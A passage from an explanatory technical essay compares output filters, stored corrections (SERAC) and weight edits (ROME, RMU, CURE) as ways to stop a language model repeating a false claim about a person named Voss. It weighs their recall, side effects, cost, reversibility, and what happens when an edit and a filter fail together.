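Like an output filter, the classifier must recognise rewordings while leaving similar questions alone. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' tests, it recognised 98.5% of simple rewordings but only 85.5% of questions that followed from the correction less directly. It correctly left alone 96.7% of similar questions outside the correction's scope, but only 70.6% on a set of fact-checking claims. The small model answered 98.7% of the harder rewordings correctly when it had the right correction, so most of the errors came from recognition.

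*Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that when SERAC mistakenly matches a question to an irrelevant correction, the small model can't ignore the correction and answer as the original model would have. SERAC also checks only the question. A request for a history of corruption in Harbour Ward doesn't resemble the stored question about Voss, so the false claim may appear in the third paragraph of the answer.

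Weight edits have the same problem, though it is harder to see. *ALOE* (2026) calls it the address problem, because the same change can miss paraphrases or affect neighbouring facts, depending on which inputs activate it. In ROME, the fraction s determines how much of an edit reaches another question, so it has the same function as a filter's classifier. An operator who switches from filtering to editing therefore still needs a way to recognise rewordings, but can no longer adjust it separately from the edit.

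Published scores for memory systems are weak evidence of how those systems handle truthful mentions. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, ran every available action on 1,689 questions from three common tests. Declining to apply a correction was never the only right choice, so a classifier that always chose to apply one was never penalized. When Singh withheld the relevant correction for half of the questions, a perfect classifier scored 4.2 percentage points higher than a fixed rule. Singh's system had wrong matches with confidence above 0.97, so raising its threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions.

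Recall can also be poor. In *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026), a system combining memory with small trained add-ons answered only about 63% of paraphrased questions correctly, though it scored high on the original wordings.

### The options side by side

The table assumes a filter that runs a cheap search on every answer and a judge on those about Voss.

| | Output filter | Corrections in a memory | Changed weights |
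|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on rewordings | Probably high, lower for hints and odd wordings | High for simple rewordings of the stored question, lower for its consequences | Uneven, and often poor when the model writes whole answers |
| Harm to truthful mentions | Blocks some, especially quotations | May give the stored answer to a similar question | Blocks none, but may alter true facts about Voss or others |
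| Harm to unrelated abilities | Almost none | Almost none | Small after one careful edit, often severe after many |
| Inspecting and undoing | Read the rule and delete it | Read the entry and delete it | Hard to inspect, and restoring old weights also undoes later changes |
| Speed of deployment | Quick to write, slower to test | Almost immediate once the classifier exists | Quick for one edit, slower for training on documents |
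| Cost per answer | A search for all, a judge for a few | A lookup for every question | None |
| Many claims | Needs a search to pick the relevant ones | Works in tests with dozens | Possible with some methods, with growing damage |
| Downloadable weights | Users can leave the filter out | Users can leave the memory out | The change comes with the model |
| Falsehood on a retrieved page | Can catch it in the draft | Helps only if the question matches | Often no help |

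Filters and memories add modest delays and need little storage. CURE made answers take 1.32 times as long on TOFU, where many drafts needed rewriting, so the delay would be smaller in ordinary traffic. Pan and Wang's filter took 45 milliseconds on an unrelated question. Skipping its first stage, which uses embeddings, meant the language model had to check every question. This raised the time to 139 milliseconds and wrongful refusals from 3% to 27%. SERAC's lookup added 5 milliseconds to an 87-millisecond answer in one test, and each correction took up about 3 kilobytes.

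An operator may need to undo a correction if the facts change or the correction was wrong. Singh's memory system adds an entry in 5 to 15 milliseconds, and deleting the entry removes its effect completely. Pan and Wang's rules work the same way, and adding rules for 20 successive requests barely affected the earlier ones. When Kim and colleagues made 20 successive requests, a model trained with NPO became practically unusable after the first few, and one trained with RMU fell to about 75% of its original usefulness by the last. With CURE, the model's usefulness stayed stable.

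One clear advantage of changing the weights is that the change also applies to copies of the model that people download and run elsewhere, whereas a filter on the developer's servers does not. But, as Thaker and colleagues note, anyone who has a version from before the change can keep using it.

In Cohen and colleagues' tests of an edit's consequences, stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the model. It did better again when Singh used the same tests, scoring 0.40 on one model and 0.44 on another, against 0.14 and 0.17 for AlphaEdit. Even 0.44 is too low to make a filter unnecessary.

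### Using both

An edit reduces how often the model drafts the claim and a filter catches drafts that contain it, so it seems natural to combine them. Suppose the model drafts the false claim 100 times a day and the filter misses 5% of those drafts, so five reach users. If an edit cuts the number of false drafts to ten a day and the filter still misses 5%, one reaches users every two days on average.

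That calculation assumes that the edit and the filter fail independently. But the ten surviving drafts may be the ones with unusual wordings, such as hints or descriptions that never mention the name. If the filter misses 40% of these, four leak each day. The edit then reduces daily leaks only from five to four, even though it eliminates 90% of the false drafts, because the filter was already catching almost all of the drafts it eliminates.

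In general, let w be the share of false drafts that belong to one type of wording, e the share of that type that survives the edit, and m the filter's miss rate on it. With N false drafts a day before the edit,

leaks per day = N × the sum of w × e × m over all types

Multiplying the average e by the average m gives the right answer only if the types that survive the edit are no harder for the filter to catch than the rest.

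There is good evidence that an edit's failures cluster in unusual wordings. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method that stores new facts under short runs of words. After 2,000 edits, the researchers tested 4,000 new paraphrases. Of these, 78 (1.95%) contained none of the runs linked to the edited fact, and they accounted for 50.36% of all failures. These figures imply that about 70 of the 78 failed, or 90%, compared with fewer than 2% of the other paraphrases. The method depends on shared words more directly than most, so the clustering may be weaker with other methods.

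Nobody seems to have measured whether a filter misses the same wordings that survive an edit. Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate, because they tested RMU (a weight edit) and CURE (a filter) separately on the same questions. With 100 direct and 100 indirect questions, the original model would leak about 114 times. CURE alone would leave about 7 leaks, and RMU alone about 19, most of them on indirect questions. If the two failed independently, using both would leave about 1.1. But CURE misses 31% of the leaks on indirect questions and only 2% on direct ones. If it missed the same shares of the leaks that RMU leaves, about 4.6 would remain. The equal mix of questions is arbitrary, and the two methods may also tend to fail on the same questions within each kind, but their failures look closer to overlapping than to being independent.

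Research on judges gives further reason to doubt that errors are independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tend to make the same errors, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other helped little. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overrate weaker models, particularly those from the same company, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. This last problem should matter less for Voss, since the specification states which claim the judge should look for.

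An operator who uses both methods therefore has to measure the filter's recall again on false answers from the edited model, because the old figure was measured on a mix of wordings that no longer exists. Aiming the weight change at wordings the filter tends to miss would also help, for example by training the model on correct answers to the questions that produced the missed drafts. In the example, eliminating just five of the odd drafts would prevent two leaks a day, compared with one for eliminating all 90 ordinary drafts.
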